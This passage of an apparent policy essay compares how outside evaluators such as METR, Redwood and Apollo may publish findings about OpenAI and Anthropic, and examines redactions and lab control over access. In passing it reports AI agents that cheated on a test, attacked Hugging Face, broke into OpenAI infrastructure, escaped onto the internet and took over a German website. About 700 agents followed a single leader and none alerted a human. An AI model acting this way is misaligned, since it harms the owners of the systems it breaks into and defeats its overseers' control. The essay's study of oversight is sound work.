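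Companies set different rules for what evaluators can publish. The table compares three arrangements, using terms reported by Mowshowitz, by CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, and by Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The first two arrangements began before the September pledges, and Anthropic treats METR's study of its research speed as separate from its new programme.

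| Arrangement | Outsiders | What they publish | Rules on redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | 2 people for 3 weeks | A broad summary; OpenAI got a 61-page report | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | A public version of the full report | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could say so and explain whether its findings depended on it |
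| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November | 6 people for 4 months | Two reports | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

The rules have become more favourable to evaluators, although Apollo has not yet tested the newest ones. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

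### What outsiders found after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the July attack, and the two groups published their findings in August. They corrected OpenAI's account of the agents' aims, finding that the agents already had a way to cheat on the test. One agent led the attack and about 700 followed. No agent alerted a human, and at most six considered it.

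This is good evidence that invited outsiders can correct a lab's account and publish embarrassing facts about it without disclosing a training method. But WVIA reports that OpenAI shared limited data and that the investigators called their review "brief". Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, half-jokingly called it a "slop-vestigation" because his team had relied so heavily on AI to analyse the records. It also remained partly unclear why the agents behaved as they did. METR has proposed that investigators try to explain such behaviour by also examining the training conditions that might have encouraged it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

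The agents had also broken into part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which Kokotajlo and others considered more alarming than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI released few details about that break-in and asked no outsiders to investigate it.

Researchers whom OpenAI hadn't invited found another incident. They reported that agents, probably from a separate group, had escaped onto the internet starting in May and turned a German website into a message board. They wrote that OpenAI appeared to know and had never disclosed it. They could discover this because the agents left public traces, but only people with access to OpenAI's systems could have found agents that stayed inside them. So outsiders can't assume that a lab's published safety findings are complete, and the law doesn't ensure that they are. California requires companies to report "critical" incidents, but WVIA describes the threshold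 as high.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is a harder test, because it concerns how the company builds its models. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic let METR see historical data on the efficiency of its training algorithms, results for unreleased models, computing use and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 people, though not on the most sensitive subjects, and submitted a full report of about 100 pages.

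METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. The main public evidence is a benchmark index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

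METR also relied on evidence that readers can't see. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them much as a critic of publication might, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and risk "handing out a road map for others to go faster".

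That explanation is plausible for estimates of algorithmic progress, and a list of bottlenecks could tell a rival where to invest. But only Anthropic and METR know whether every redaction was necessary. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, had no inside information but suspected, according to Mowshowitz, that the full report contained perplexity scores like those OpenAI had just published. If Calvin was right, Anthropic withheld in early November something it was willing to publish in part a month later.

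METR's earlier work for OpenAI was redacted much less. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that its 2025 report on GPT-5 left out some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, details of a checklist and some context about an interim report, and that none of these omissions affected the conclusions. Part of the difference comes from the subject. Evaluators can publish less as their work gets closer to a company's methods, and METR needs internal measurements to explain a company's research speed but not to describe a model's behaviour.

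Outside reviewers with private access can catch things that other outsiders can't. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic wrote that it "seems plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and judged that the public report understated the acceleration.

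METR depends on Anthropic for access but has still criticised it. In May, METR (2026) wrote of an earlier Anthropic risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," partly because it thought the company had drawn too much from a small staff survey. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

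For these reasons, the table lists embedded evaluators as providing much scrutiny. They do little for outside research, because other researchers get conclusions they can't build on. Embedded evaluators may reduce suspicion, since rivals have more reason to believe METR than a competitor's claims about itself, but news that Anthropic is moving twice as fast could also alarm them. A careless lab can also refuse to let evaluators in.

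### Access by permission

Critics object that the lab chooses which outsiders get access. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. METR takes no payment, but Anthropic offered a job to a member of the METR team, who declined. METR disclosed the offer and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

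Restricted access also means that few people look. METR's study of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, whereas Kokotajlo wants thousands of outside researchers to have access. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of experience being examined. Having few evaluators matters less when they have a specific claim to check, as METR did with Anthropic's August report, than when nobody knows where the fault lies.

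The most serious weakness is that a lab can withdraw its permission, in whole or in part. Midway through METR's study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capability and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. If so, evaluators could lose much of their access even while their contract stayed in force.

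Outside researchers can assess open models without the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of models from DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement, while METR assessed GPT-5 and Claude in partnership with their developers. Konwinski's public research commons is meant to let researchers work without the labs' permission.

A defender of restricted access can reply that a lab can't withdraw a publication that proves harmful. Companies fear that evaluators will leak secrets to competitors, according to CNA, but a lab can remove an evaluator who does so the same day. It can only warn people about a published method that turns out to help a reckless developer or teach models to evade monitoring. Krakovna similarly argued that if all the code for a very advanced system were released, anyone with enough computing power could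 run it and its makers would struggle to shut it down.

The strength of this reply depends on how soon others would have found the method anyway. But a lab is most likely to withdraw access when evaluators are close to finding something it wants to hide.

Governments or contracts could make permission harder to withdraw. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators read METR's full report without revealing it to Anthropic's rivals. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI prevents the company from removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but the protection covers only one four-month project.
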